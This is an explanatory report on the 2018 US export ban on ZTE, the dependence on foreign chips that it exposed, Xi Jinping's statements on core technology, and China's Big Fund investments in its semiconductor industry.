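# ZTE's 2018 crisis and China's drive for semiconductor self-reliance

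## The 2018 ban on ZTE and the dependence it exposed

In April 2018 the United States government barred companies from supplying American technology to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment and smartphones. Within a month ZTE had stopped most of its work. The ban ended after 88 days, once the company had paid a large penalty and agreed to replace its leadership. Chinese leaders, newspapers and business people called the episode a warning about "core technology" (核心技术), the leadership's term for technologies an industry depends on, above all chips and basic software. Afterward, the state put more money into semiconductors, and Chinese companies built their own processors for artificial intelligence. It is harder to establish how much of this the ban caused, because China had made self-reliance in chips an official goal well before 2018.

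ZTE, based in Shenzhen, was then China's second-largest maker of telecom equipment after Huawei. It employed 75,000 people, according to *Trump Tweet Could Save 75,000 ZTE Jobs* (Tang, 2018). Its 2017 revenue was 108.8 billion yuan ($17.2 billion), and almost 40 percent of its staff worked in research (China Daily, *ZTE reports revenue over 100b yuan in 2017*, 2018). About 59 percent of revenue came from networks sold to phone companies and 32 percent from consumer products such as phones. An investment bank estimated that ZTE held around 10 percent of the world market for telecom equipment and 30 percent of China's, according to Caixin Global's *China Should Slash Reliance on Foreign Chips*, an opinion article from the week of the ban.

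### From the Iran contracts to the denial order

The case began with two contracts to build phone networks in Iran, which ZTE finalized in December 2010. Each was worth hundreds of millions of dollars and required American components, which ZTE could not legally send to Iran without a license. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions* describes how the company evaded this rule. ZTE took control of a small firm, Beijing 8 Star, which was to buy the American parts so that ZTE's name stayed off them. In the end ZTE bought and shipped the goods itself, packing them among its own equipment and leaving them off the customs forms. It paused the shipments after Reuters reported on the sales in March 2012, then resumed them through another intermediary. By January 2016 it had sent Iran about $32 million of American goods. A team of about 13 employees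 purged the later sales from the company's databases, and ZTE set their e-mail accounts to delete everything each night.

ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegal export, obstruction of justice and making a false statement. The case also covered 283 shipments to North Korea. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017), the penalties came to $1.19 billion: $661 million to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, about $430 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and about $101 million to the Treasury. The bureau suspended $300 million of its share, so ZTE paid $892 million. It also suspended a seven-year denial order, which would forbid anyone to supply ZTE with goods, software or technology subject to US export rules. The bureau could bring the order into force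 if ZTE broke the terms of its probation.

ZTE broke the terms of its settlement by making false statements about staff discipline. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it told the US government that it had punished, or soon would punish, 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for details. About a month later ZTE sent out the letters of reprimand it had described in 2016 and admitted that its statements had been false. All but one of the employees had also received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE asked why it would risk a sanction that would "effectively destroy the Company" merely to avoid sending reprimands and docking bonuses. The bureau replied in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation, and that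 if $892 million in penalties had not made it truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to. The bureau issued the order on April 15, 2018, and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced it the next day.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) described the ban as a regulatory action unrelated to the trade dispute then under way with China. Many Chinese observers doubted that. Zhou (2018), in *When the Chips are Down*, reported a suspicion that Washington had set the ban to run until March 2025 to match the industrial plan Made in China 2025 and throttle Chinese technology. The end date follows from the 2017 settlement, which set a maximum of seven years, and the bureau counted them from March 13, 2018, the day it warned ZTE that it might act. This does not explain why the bureau chose the full term when it could have set a shorter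 one.

On May 9 ZTE told investors that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased" (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). Four days later President Donald Trump tweeted that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business, adding, "Too many jobs in China lost" (Trump, 2018, *Tweets of May 13, 2018*). He later told reporters that Xi had asked him to look into the matter (Klein, *Donald Trump says US reconsiders ZTE penalties as favour to Xi Jinping*). Both governments were now bargaining over the ban's removal. Chinese ministers had made relief for ZTE a condition of trade talks, according to James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, *ZTE, the Telecom Wars, and Cyber Spies*).

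Commerce announced a new settlement on June 7. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* raised the bureau's civil penalty to $1.761 billion. ZTE had paid $361 million of that in 2017. It now owed another $1 billion and had to place $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the rules again within ten years. It had 30 days to replace its entire board and dismiss everyone at or above the rank of senior vice president. It also had to pay for a compliance coordinator chosen by the bureau, with a staff of at least six. The bureau imposed a new denial order, again suspended, for the same ten years. The department ended the ban after ZTE deposited the escrow money (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). Crowell & Moring (2018), a law firm, dates that announcement to July 13, 88 days after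 Ross made the ban public.

### Why a ban on parts stopped the whole company

American firms supplied a minority of what ZTE bought, though estimates of the share differ. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, put it at more than a quarter of components. An opinion article in Caixin Global put it at "as much as 40%" of chips and other components, a figure from the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The two estimates may cover different goods, and the association represented an industry that stood to gain from alarm about imports. The difference matters little to whether ZTE could keep working, because a factory cannot ship a device that lacks even one essential part.

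ZTE relied on American suppliers for its smartphones. It bought 70 percent of its smartphone chips from Qualcomm, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A phone's chipset combines the processor that runs its software with the modem that connects it to the network. Other firms sold chipsets, but Lewis judged them not as good, and changing the chipset of a finished phone means redesigning and retesting the circuit board. ZTE also bought screen materials from Corning and audio technology from Dolby. The ban also put ZTE's access to Google's Android operating system in doubt.

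ZTE's larger business, network equipment, was similarly exposed. Intel and Micron, which make processors and memory chips, were its largest and third-largest suppliers. ZTE relied on Oclaro and Acacia for the optical parts that send data through glass fiber. It was the biggest customer of both companies, so the ban hurt them too. A writer in Caixin Global expected production of routers, base stations and microwave transmitters to stop, since no one else could supply the parts in the short term.

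ZTE also could not get by on simpler components while it looked for substitutes for the advanced ones. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the order covered even common off-the-shelf electronics and commercial software. ZTE reportedly had stocks for about two months, yet it halted operations after little more than three weeks. The order's wording may explain some of the difference. It barred ZTE from using, storing or selling controlled items that had already left the United States, which on a plain reading included the chips in its own warehouses.

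It is less certain that the ban would have put ZTE out of business. The company maintained that it had enough cash to meet its obligations, DW reported. Lewis called the episode a "near-death experience" but thought Beijing would have kept ZTE alive with loans or subsidies until it found other suppliers. On that view, the ban could stop ZTE's production while it lasted without forcing the company to close.

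### China's chip industry in 2018

ZTE's reliance on foreign chips was typical of Chinese industry. China used more than half of the world's chips and imported $260.1 billion worth of them in 2017, roughly double what it spent on foreign crude oil, Zhou noted.

Chip designers lay out circuits with specialized software, known as electronic design automation, and a factory then builds those circuits on a disc of silicon. Many chip companies only design, and pay a foundry to do the manufacturing. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's largest is the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometers. The number is now more a label than a measurement, but a smaller one means a more advanced process, which makes smaller, faster and more efficient chips.

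China was weaker in manufacturing than in design. According to Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry*, SMIC had only just mastered the 28-nanometer process when Intel, TSMC and Samsung were already developing 7-nanometer ones. The article puts SMIC at least five to ten years behind.

China also had gaps in chip design. Zhu Jing of the Beijing Semiconductor Industry Association told Caixin Global that imports made up as much as 95 percent of what China used in three categories: high-end central processors, design software, and field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips that buyers can reconfigure after manufacture. That figure is an upper bound and covers only the most demanding products. Zhu rated domestic central processors at 30 to 50 percent of the efficiency of Intel's, though China was catching up in this area because the state had favored it. Huang Bowen,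 an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China "hasn't begun to close the gap" in programmable chips and graphics processors, the latter of which later became central to AI.

Huawei seemed better protected, since its HiSilicon unit designed the chips for its more expensive phones. Caixin Global's opinion writer expected a similar ban to harm Huawei much less than ZTE. Minyuan Zhao, a management professor at Wharton, was more cautious, saying that Huawei's main business was network equipment, which used many specialized foreign parts that would be uneconomical for Huawei to make. A company that designs its own chips also still needs a foundry to manufacture them. The American restrictions that began in 2019 would test how well protected Huawei was.

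The dependence was partly commercial. Gu Wenjun, chief analyst at the research firm ICwise, told Zhou that Chinese device makers bought foreign chips unless a domestic one performed as well and cost less. Some used domestic offers mainly to bargain down their foreign suppliers. Chinese chip makers treated their domestic suppliers the same way. This made sense for a company like ZTE as long as foreign supply was secure, and Zhao observed that firms had planned on that assumption for 30 years. Gu said that no country had a complete chip industry of its own and that building one could take China 30 to 50 years or longer.

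### Self-reliance as policy before the ban

The Chinese government had supported chip makers since at least 2000. Wei Shaojun, who directed Tsinghua University's Institute of Microelectronics, told Caixin Global that officials had long trusted the market to build the industry, and that this was "actually not feasible." In June 2014, the government issued a more ambitious guideline, which aimed for annual chip revenue of 870 billion yuan by 2020 and world-class technology in key areas. A state investment fund followed the same year.

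The State Council, China's cabinet, followed in May 2015 with Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to move the country into advanced manufacturing, with chips among its priorities. One goal was for China to supply 40 percent of its own core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. *Embattled ZTE Is Back on Track, But Its Core Problem Remains* (Barrett, 2018) reports that officials stopped talking about the plan in public when the trade war with the United States intensified in 2018, but did not cancel it.

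Companies were acting on these goals too. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company controlled by Tsinghua University, spent about $2.7 billion in 2013 and 2014 on two Shanghai chip designers, Spreadtrum and RDA Microelectronics. Others formed joint ventures with foreign firms, although Gu warned that a foreign partner would never hand over its core technology to a future competitor. In 2016, after Xi called for more domestic chip making, 27 leading members of the industry formed an alliance to promote it. From January 1, 2018, three and a half months before the order against ZTE, Chinese chip makers could claim tax exemptions lasting two to five years.

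## How Xi Jinping, the press and the public responded

Xi Jinping spoke about core technology several times in the six weeks after the ban, and newspapers and business leaders took up the theme. He had already made most of the same points in 2016, so the speeches were less of a reply to Washington than they seem when read on their own.

### What Xi said before the ban

On April 19, 2016, Xi addressed a conference on cybersecurity and "informatization," the party's term for spreading digital technology through the economy and government. In his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016), he called foreign control of core technology China's "greatest hidden danger." He said an internet company that relied on imported components was like a house on someone else's foundations and might collapse "at the first blow," however large it grew.

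Xi counted three kinds of technology as core: basic technologies that many products share, "asymmetric" or "trump card" technologies, and frontier technologies that could disrupt existing industries. Zhejiang Online (2016), a regional news site, described the trump cards as technologies with a deterrent effect. ZTE's imported chips would probably count as basic technology. Xi said China stood at the same starting line as other countries in these areas, though later in the speech he admitted a "great disparity" in core technology.

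Xi asked his audience to work out which technologies China could import safely, which it could import and then improve, which it could develop with foreign partners, and which it had to develop alone. He did not want China to make everything itself, but he said it would have to develop the most important technologies itself because it could not obtain them by opening its market or paying for them. He also complained that heavy research spending had brought few clear results, and welcomed the idea of a chip makers' alliance.

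### The speech of April 20, 2018

Xi returned to the subject on April 20, 2018, four days after Ross announced the ban, at a second conference on cybersecurity and informatization. State media published only a summary, which DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, published in English as *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech* (2018). In it, Xi calls core technologies "important instruments of the state" and urges faster breakthroughs, but he doesn't mention ZTE or the United States. Zhao and Stanton (2018), in *SinoTech*, reported that Xi also promised state support for companies hit by US trade actions, but the summary contains no such promise.

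The ban is unlikely to have prompted the conference. All seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest decision-making body, attended, as did officials from every province and representatives of the armed forces, state-owned companies and major news organizations. Organizers would have struggled to assemble them in the four days after the ban. The party had another reason to hold the meeting, since it had recently raised its leading group for internet policy to the rank of a commission. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* notes that the conference opened two years and a day after the 2016 speech.

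Xi's speechwriters could still have changed the text after the ban, but the summary shows little sign that they did. Only one paragraph covers core technology, and others cover online propaganda, network security, the digital economy, military use of civilian technology and international internet governance. Xi had already used the phrase 国之重器 in the 2016 speech, where the translator rendered it as "national treasure," and Zhejiang Online quoted it in May 2016. DigiChina translated it as "important instruments of the state" and listed it among Xi's notable phrases of 2018. Xi's appeal for determination, perseverance and focus also dates from 2016.

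### Wuhan and after

The Politburo discussed key technology on April 23, according to *In the Face of Adversity* (2018), an editorial in the state magazine Beijing Review. Three days later in Wuhan, Xi attended a symposium on developing the Yangtze River region and visited FiberHome, a maker of optical communications equipment, according to Zhang's China Daily report *President* (2018). He also toured chip makers and told them that "independent core technology determines the survival of businesses," Zhao and Stanton reported.

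Xi spoke more sharply on this trip than before. He recalled that China had built nuclear weapons and a satellite in years of hardship, and said that in technology "we must cast aside illusions and rely on ourselves." In *UK, Japan Companies Help China to Counter US's Tech Leverage*, Schrader (2018) took this to mean that the party would no longer let China depend on other countries for crucial processors.

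Of all Xi's statements that spring, these are the most likely to reflect the ban. In 2016 he had followed that year's conference with a similar visit, also on April 26, to a research institute. The Shanghai news site Kankanews reported at the time that he said an economy of China's size could not depend entirely on other countries for innovation, but that China would hold to its strategy of openness. His reported remarks in 2018 put more weight on hardship and self-reliance.

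On May 28 Xi addressed the national academies of science and engineering. The academies had probably set the date before the ban, since he had spoken at their joint meetings in June 2014 and May 2016. In the portion published as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021), he said that China still had bottlenecks in high-end chips, machine tools, basic software and materials. He argued that the country could guarantee its economic and defense security only by holding core technologies in its own hands. Kankanews had quoted him making the same argument in nearly the same words two years earlier. He used the word "chokepoint" (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck") in this speech but not at the 2016 conference.

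Xi again ruled out isolation, saying that China's own innovation was "innovation in an open environment" and that the country could "absolutely not go forward with closed doors." This makes it hard to read the Wuhan remarks as a decision to give up foreign technology.

The party journal *Qiushi* printed this portion of the speech in March 2021. DigiChina's introduction to its translation calls the speech previously unreleased, but its main message had been public from the start. The day after Xi spoke, *Xi calls for breakthrough in technology* (Hu, 2018) reported that he wanted breakthroughs in fields "subject to other countries' control." The timing had more to do with the 14th Five-Year Plan, China's economic program from 2021, which the government released at about the same time. *Xi speech reminds cadres that China is staying the course*, from the Berlin think tank MERICS, treated the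 publication as a sign of continuity.

Xi kept to this line in later years, but the American restrictions on Huawei from 2019 gave him another reason to do so, so his later statements cannot be attributed to ZTE alone. In *在科学家座谈会上的讲话* (2020), a speech to scientists that September, he linked faster innovation to a changing international environment, but also gave domestic reasons, including better-quality growth and higher living standards. In May 2021 he called self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic support for national development," according to Xinhua (2021), the state news agency. His *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference, National Science and Technology Awards Conference* (2024) still warned of weaknesses in original research and talent and promised international cooperation. Caixin Global's *China's US import dependence is narrowing unevenly* (2026) counted 158 categories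 of goods in which China was still more than 30 percent dependent on the United States.

### The 35 chokepoints

Chinese leaders rarely specified which technologies other countries controlled. The science ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, did so in 2018 in a series of 35 articles, each on a technology that China had to import. The series ran from April to July, according to The Register's *The semi-secret list of techs Beijing really really wishes it didn't have*. The articles named foreign suppliers and considered what would happen if those suppliers stopped selling, according to a study of the series by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

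CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* lists the technologies in order of publication, beginning with photolithography machines, microchips and operating systems. Most of the others have little to do with chips. They include aviation-grade steel, heavy-duty gas turbines, electron microscopes, lithium battery separators and the main bearings of tunnel-boring machines. The ban may have prompted the series, which began in the same month. The newsletter The Asymmetric describes the list as part of China's reaction after the United States showed it could cripple two leading Chinese technology companies. If the second company is Huawei, that explanation is only partly right, because the series ended before the 2019 restrictions. The range of subjects also suggests that the editors were drawing on concerns that predated the ZTE case and extended beyond it.

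Photolithography, the first entry, shows how a chokepoint works. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon disc coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The light alters the coating where it lands, so the factory can wash away part of the coating and etch the material exposed underneath. The factory repeats this dozens of times with different masks to build up the layers of a chip. Finer circuits need a more precise machine, and in 2018 only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made the most advanced type.

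Replacing the final product removes only the most visible part of the dependence on foreign suppliers. If a Chinese phone maker had replaced an American chip with one made by SMIC, it would no longer have needed the American supplier, but SMIC would still have needed foreign lithography machines to make the substitute. High-end photoresist and chip-design software are separate entries on the newspaper's list. A ban on any of these could stop production, just as a missing component could stop ZTE's.

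The articles attributed much of the problem to Chinese companies themselves. CSET found that both private and state-owned firms often bought vital parts from trusted foreign suppliers because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Chinese universities and institutes also made advances that never became commercial products. Xi had raised both problems in 2016, when he said that new Chinese products would naturally have faults and would never improve if nobody used them. Speeches alone had not changed firms' buying habits, but a ban gave them a commercial reason to change.

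The series also described progress in replacing imports through Chinese research, reverse engineering and the purchase of companies. The Wire China's *What China Needs* called the articles "unusually candid." In 2025, Amber Zhang still used the list in *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* to assess how far China had come.

### Executives and investors

China's dependence on foreign chips surprised many people outside the industry. A June 2018 New York Times column, *Near-Collapse of ZTE May Be China's Sputnik Moment*, compared the ban to the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which had alarmed Americans about their own technology. The columnist's friends, including a novelist and a philosophy professor, asked how far behind China was in chips, and some asked what a chip was. "China's prosperity was built on sand," said Dong Jielin, who taught at Tsinghua University.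 She blamed propaganda about the technology boom for drowning out more sober voices.

Pony Ma, chief executive of the internet company Tencent, also said in May that the ZTE incident had made it clear China could not compete on advanced mobile payments alone if it lacked devices, chips and operating systems. Jack Ma of Alibaba reportedly said that a real company is defined by its responsibility and its mastery of core technologies, not its market value. His remark is weaker evidence of the ban's effect, because he made it at an April summit to which Xi had just sent a letter stressing innovation, and it closely resembles what Xi had said about internet companies in 2016.

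Investors faced public criticism. At a conference in Shanghai in late April, several leading venture capitalists admitted that too much money had gone to startups that could go public quickly. Few investors had wanted to pay for long-term research. "The public is saying that investors are bastards," said Ni Zewang, chairman of Shenzhen Capital Group. Allen Zhu, who backed the ride-hailing company Didi, said he had invested in a few chip startups years before and lost his money.

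This reluctance seemed to be fading. Albert Liu, chief executive of the chip startup Kneron, told The New York Times that one in four investors used to show interest in his company, but that nine in ten of the 50 he met in May did. His figures describe interest in one company rather than money invested, but industry observers told Caixin Global that they expected capital to flood into chips after the ban.

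Gree Electric Appliances, the world's largest maker of home air conditioners, announced that it would spend $7.8 billion on chip research and development over three years. Gree had already begun making chips for its air conditioners three years earlier, to cut costs and gain more control over its supplies. But Tang Xiaohui, the executive in charge of chips, said the company had learned from ZTE's troubles how important it was to make its own. "We've got to have a Plan B," he said, though he conceded that Gree's chips might not match American ones.

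### Patriotism and self-criticism

The ban set off a "widespread patriotic reaction," Huang wrote in *US tech ban on ZTE has exposed China's Achilles' heel*. The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, argued that American supply was unreliable and that China "must prepare for the worst." *Beijing Review* compared inventing applications without the underlying technology to "planting vegetables in someone else's garden." Many people suspected that Washington wanted to hold back a rising rival, according to China-US Focus' *How the ZTE Case Will Affect U.S.-China Relations* (2018). Wang Zhihua of Tsinghua University's Institute of Microelectronics described sanctions as an unavoidable consequence of starting late.

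But Chinese officials also found fault with ZTE. According to China-US Focus, a widely quoted report from the commission that supervises state-owned companies called the company's conduct "stupid" and "short-sighted." Huang described the affair as China's worst corporate failure in recent memory and criticized how Chinese companies are run. The Ministry of Commerce said that China always requires its companies "to obey the laws and policies of the host country," though its spokesman also warned that the ban would cost tens of thousands of American jobs. Zhao and Stanton suggested that the ministry was restrained because China pursues much of its own trade policy through domestic regulators and insists that companies comply with them, so it would look hypocritical if it condemned an American regulator for enforcing the rules.

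Commentators also disagreed about the remedy. Liberals argued that China's education system, business environment and weak rule of law had held back innovation and needed reform. Others wanted the state to direct research more forcefully and cited the American Apollo program as a model. *People's Daily*, the party's official newspaper, took Xi's position on foreign technology and warned that "closure will eventually lead to a blind alley."

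The published debate was probably milder than the private one. *The New York Times* reported that by June some articles critical of China's lagging chip industry had disappeared from the Chinese internet. The censorship was selective, since *Science and Technology Daily* kept describing the country's technological weaknesses until July.

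## The second national chip investment fund

In October 2019, eighteen months after the ban on ZTE, China registered the second phase of the Big Fund, the usual name for its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund. The new company had 204.15 billion yuan ($28.9 billion) to invest in chips. The fund's managers had begun raising the money before the ban, but the ban could still have influenced how much they raised and what they spent it on.

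### How the Big Fund invests

The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants. Each phase is a separate company, and nearly all its shareholders are state bodies that commit a fixed amount of capital. SMIC's *Discloseable and Connected Transaction in Relation to Proposed Capital Contribution* (2020), a circular to the foundry's shareholders, lists the first fund's main owners as the Ministry of Finance (36.47 percent), the investment arm of the state-owned China Development Bank (22.29 percent), and the national tobacco company (11.14 percent).

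Sino IC Capital manages both the first and second funds under contract. The second fund typically takes a minority stake, often in a single factory. City or provincial funds invest alongside it, the chip company contributes its own money, and lenders cover the rest. The fund can later recover its money by selling its shares, which is easiest once they are publicly traded. This arrangement suits chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and can lose money for years.

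The first fund dates from September 2014 and raised 138.7 billion yuan. *国家集成电路产业基金二期成立* (2019), a Chinese stockbroker's research note, counted about 70 projects. Manufacturing received 67 percent of the investment, chip design 17 percent, packaging and testing 10 percent, and equipment and materials 6 percent. The fund bought stakes in SMIC and the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory. It also invested in ZTE, according to IndustryWeek's *China Said to be Raising Up to $31.5 Billion to Fuel Chip Dream* (2018).

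The first fund also backed acquisitions, which alarmed Washington well before 2018. President Barack Obama's commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, called the fund an attempt to expropriate the global chip supply chain, according to American Affairs' *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*.

The new factories still relied on foreign machines. Equipment can take up half of a foundry's capital spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's New Semiconductor Policies* (2021), and in 2017 a leasing company agreed to put $1.2 billion of state money into SMIC's purchases of imported equipment.

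### The second fund's capital and priorities

The second fund had 27 shareholders. According to TechNode, the Ministry of Finance was again the largest, with 22.5 billion yuan, but its share had fallen to 11 percent. Local governments contributed a larger share than before, with investment companies from Chengdu, Chongqing, Wuhan, Shanghai and Zhejiang each holding 7.35 percent, or about 15 billion yuan. The only private investor, the chip maker San'an Optoelectronics, put in 100 million yuan, about 0.05 percent of the total. The fund's chairman also chaired Yangtze Memory, so he had an interest on both sides of any deal between them.

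Some analysts give larger dollar figures. SIA's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021), a paper from the American chip industry's trade association, put the second fund at more than $35 billion without citing a source. For the fund's registered capital of 204.15 billion yuan to equal $35 billion, the exchange rate would have to be about 5.8 yuan to the dollar, but it was about 7.1 in October 2019. Tiffert gives about $32 billion, which fits the stronger yuan of later years. The yuan figure is safer because it does not change with the exchange rate and is the amount the shareholders formally committed, though it does not show how much money was spent.

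Reports of the fund's priorities changed during the fundraising. In April 2018, Firstpost cited a person with knowledge of the plans who listed memory chips, chip design and compound semiconductors, which use materials such as silicon carbide instead of silicon. By July 2019, the expected priorities were design, advanced materials and equipment, according to the South China Morning Post's *China completes second round of US$29 billion Big Fund*. Arnold (2019), in *China Invests Money in Chip Equipment*, described the shift as a lesson of recent years that factories alone would not free China from foreign suppliers.

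The second fund bought into the toolmaker AMEC, Fortune (2024) reported, and put about 1.5 billion yuan into another toolmaker, NAURA, in 2021. NAURA later supplied equipment for SMIC's new factory outside Beijing, according to *The Big Fund in Context*. In 2024 the fund also took a stake in a maker of silicon wafers, the discs on which factories build chips, according to TrendForce's *China "Big Fund" Phase II Invested in a Fab* (2024).

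Most of the second fund's money went to factories. By November 2023 the fund had invested more than 55 billion yuan in nearly 40 companies, according to TrendForce's *With two October Investments, Big Fund Phase II Commits Nearly 19 Billion* (2023). The largest deal it lists was 14.5 billion yuan for a third of a memory chip project linked to the manufacturer CXMT. The fund also committed $1.17 billion to a factory with the foundry Hua Hong, 3.75 billion yuan to the manufacturer Runpeng, and $1.5 billion to SMIC's plant in Shanghai. These four commitments total about 37 billion yuan, or two-thirds of the amount TrendForce reports. SIA gives a larger total for the two funds combined than TrendForce's count would suggest, but puts manufacturing at a similar share, 69.7 percent.

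The second fund looks much like the first by value, but this understates the change because a toolmaker needs far less capital than a factory. An investment of 1.5 billion yuan could matter a great deal to NAURA but would pay for only a small part of a new plant.

### The SMIC investment in Shanghai

SMSC, a Shanghai plant that makes 14-nanometer chips, was SMIC's most advanced. In May 2020 its owners agreed to raise its capital from $3.5 billion to $6.5 billion. The second Big Fund supplied half of the new money, and SMIC and a new Shanghai city fund supplied a quarter each. The two older state funds gave up their right to take part.

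| Shareholder | Stake before | New money | Stake after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 50.1% | $750 million | 38.5% |
| First Big Fund | 27.0% | none | 14.6% |
| Second Big Fund | none | $1.5 billion | 23.1% |
| First Shanghai fund | 22.9% | none | 12.3% |
| Second Shanghai fund | none | $750 million | 11.5% |

Each owner's stake is its total contribution divided by the plant's capital. The second Big Fund contributed $1.5 billion of the $6.5 billion, or 23.1 percent. The first fund's contribution stayed at $946.5 million while the plant's capital grew, so its stake fell by almost half.

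The four state funds ended up with more than 61 percent of the plant, but SMIC kept control. It could appoint four of the seven directors and continued to run daily operations. The owners planned to invest $9.06 billion, of which $2.56 billion would come from loans.

The money was meant to expand the plant's capacity from 6,000 wafers a month to 35,000. New investors paid the same price per share of capital as the original ones, even though the plant had revenue of only about $9 million in 2019 and lost $93.8 million. A private investor might have asked for a discount. SMIC told its shareholders that the partnership would spare it from spending large amounts of its own cash on advanced production.

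### How far the fund was a response to ZTE

The plan for a second fund predates the ban. On March 1, 2018, more than six weeks before Ross announced the order, IndustryWeek reported that the Big Fund was in talks to raise at least 150 billion yuan and hoped for 200 billion. Qilu Evening News (2018), a Chinese newspaper, gave the same range the next day. I-Connect007's *Chinese Government Continues 'Big Fund' to Support Key Semiconductor Sectors in China* also describes the fundraising as under way. That article is undated, but its latest figures are from September 2017, so the plan may be even older.

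The first fund was running out of money to commit. By September 2017 it had promised 100.3 billion yuan of its 138.7 billion, and by March 2018, according to Qilu Evening News, it had largely finished choosing its investments. A commentator in that newspaper warned that intermittent funding for chips would waste the earlier effort. China therefore had enough reason to create a second fund even without American sanctions.

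The ban did not speed up the fund either. In March 2018 its managers planned to start investing in the second half of the year. On April 25, with ZTE in crisis, a spokesman for the industry ministry confirmed the fundraising and said that "all parts are welcomed" to take part, Shine reported. Officials did use the ban to argue for investing in chips, but the invitation included foreign institutions, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut foreigners out. China Securities Journal (2018) called the fundraising basically complete that July, but the fund did not register until October 2019.

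It is harder to tell whether the ban made the fund larger. Firstpost reported on April 27, 2018, that the fund was close to raising 120 billion yuan. Its sources dismissed the range of 150 to 200 billion reported in March as an exaggeration meant to "make it sound scary." They also said that Beijing now planned to invest more in the chip sector because of trade tensions. If Firstpost's sources were right about the original target, the final sum was 70 percent higher, and the ban could explain part of the increase. If the March reports were right, the fund finished only 2 percent above the top of its target. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but the March range was reported earlier and is closer to the final sum. *China IC 'Big Fund' Phase II Aims Self-Sufficiency* (Liu, 2019) described the final amount as only slightly above market expectations.

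The ban most plausibly influenced the choice of investments. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that April 2018 was the decisive moment for Chinese chip strategy. On this account, the leadership began to treat chips mainly as a matter of national security, and the state directed subsidies toward chokepoints instead of the most profitable opportunities. The growing emphasis on equipment and materials between April 2018 and July 2019 fits that argument.

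But other events in those 15 months could have had the same effect. The United States restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker, in 2018 and to Huawei in May 2019. ZTE had lost access to finished components, whereas Fujian Jinhua needed machines to make chips, so its case showed the weakness in equipment more directly. CSIS lists both cases among the other causes of the shift, along with the Dutch government's decision to block exports of the most advanced lithography machines.

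The second fund's investment in SMIC's Shanghai plant also expanded a project that the state had chosen to support 11 weeks before the ban. On January 30, 2018, the first Big Fund had agreed to help raise the plant's capital from $210 million to $3.5 billion.

### Corruption, failures and results

In 2022 China's anticorruption agency announced that it was investigating the head of the Big Fund and the chief executive of its management company. Prosecutors charged the chief executive with bribery in March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. Lee wrote in *China's Big Fund 3.0* that the second phase had suffered from poor investment choices as well as corruption, and that it needed stricter oversight.

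Tsinghua Unigroup, the group behind Yangtze Memory, had benefited from the fund's money but defaulted on several large bonds, according to American Affairs. A more notorious failure, the would-be TSMC rival Wuhan Hongxin, shut down in June 2021 after three years of investment. The Wuhan government backed it, so its collapse is better evidence about local spending than about the Big Fund. Of the more than 110 projects Chinese firms had announced since 2014, SIA counted 40 factories in operation and 14 projects suspended by July 2021. In October 2020, China's economic planning agency had complained of "chaotic" development and of companies that "blindly entered into projects."

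Chinese chip manufacturing expanded by nearly 25 percent a year after 2014, which American Affairs attributes partly to the fund. The stockbroker's note also credits the fund with progress. It reports that China's chip sales reached 361 billion yuan in 2015, above the official target of 350 billion, but the fund was then barely a year old, too young to have had much effect on sales.

The Shanghai plant is stronger evidence. It helped SMIC move from 28-nanometer chips in 2018 to 14-nanometer ones by mid-2020, and state funds had supplied almost half of the plant's original capital. SMIC might have managed this without the state funds, but it would have had to find $1.7 billion elsewhere.

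China was building more factories for older types of chips than demand seemed to justify, and its foundries were in a price war, according to a 2024 analysis from IGCC, a University of California research institute.

### The third fund

China set up a third fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, more than the first two combined. In *Beijing sets up US$1.2 billion semiconductor fund as China splurges on chips*, Shen compared it to the $53 billion in incentives under the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The comparison is rough because the Big Fund expects shares in return for its money. Its capital also has to last 15 years, until 2039, according to The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push*, which describes the fund as a response to American-led sanctions on China's chip sector. By 2024, those sanctions were much broader than any in the ZTE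 case.

Analysts expected the third fund to favor equipment, materials and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. Li reported in *China's Big Fund Phase 3* that the fund began with 160 billion yuan of investment around the start of 2025. Local governments kept adding their own money, including a 45 billion yuan fund in Shanghai.

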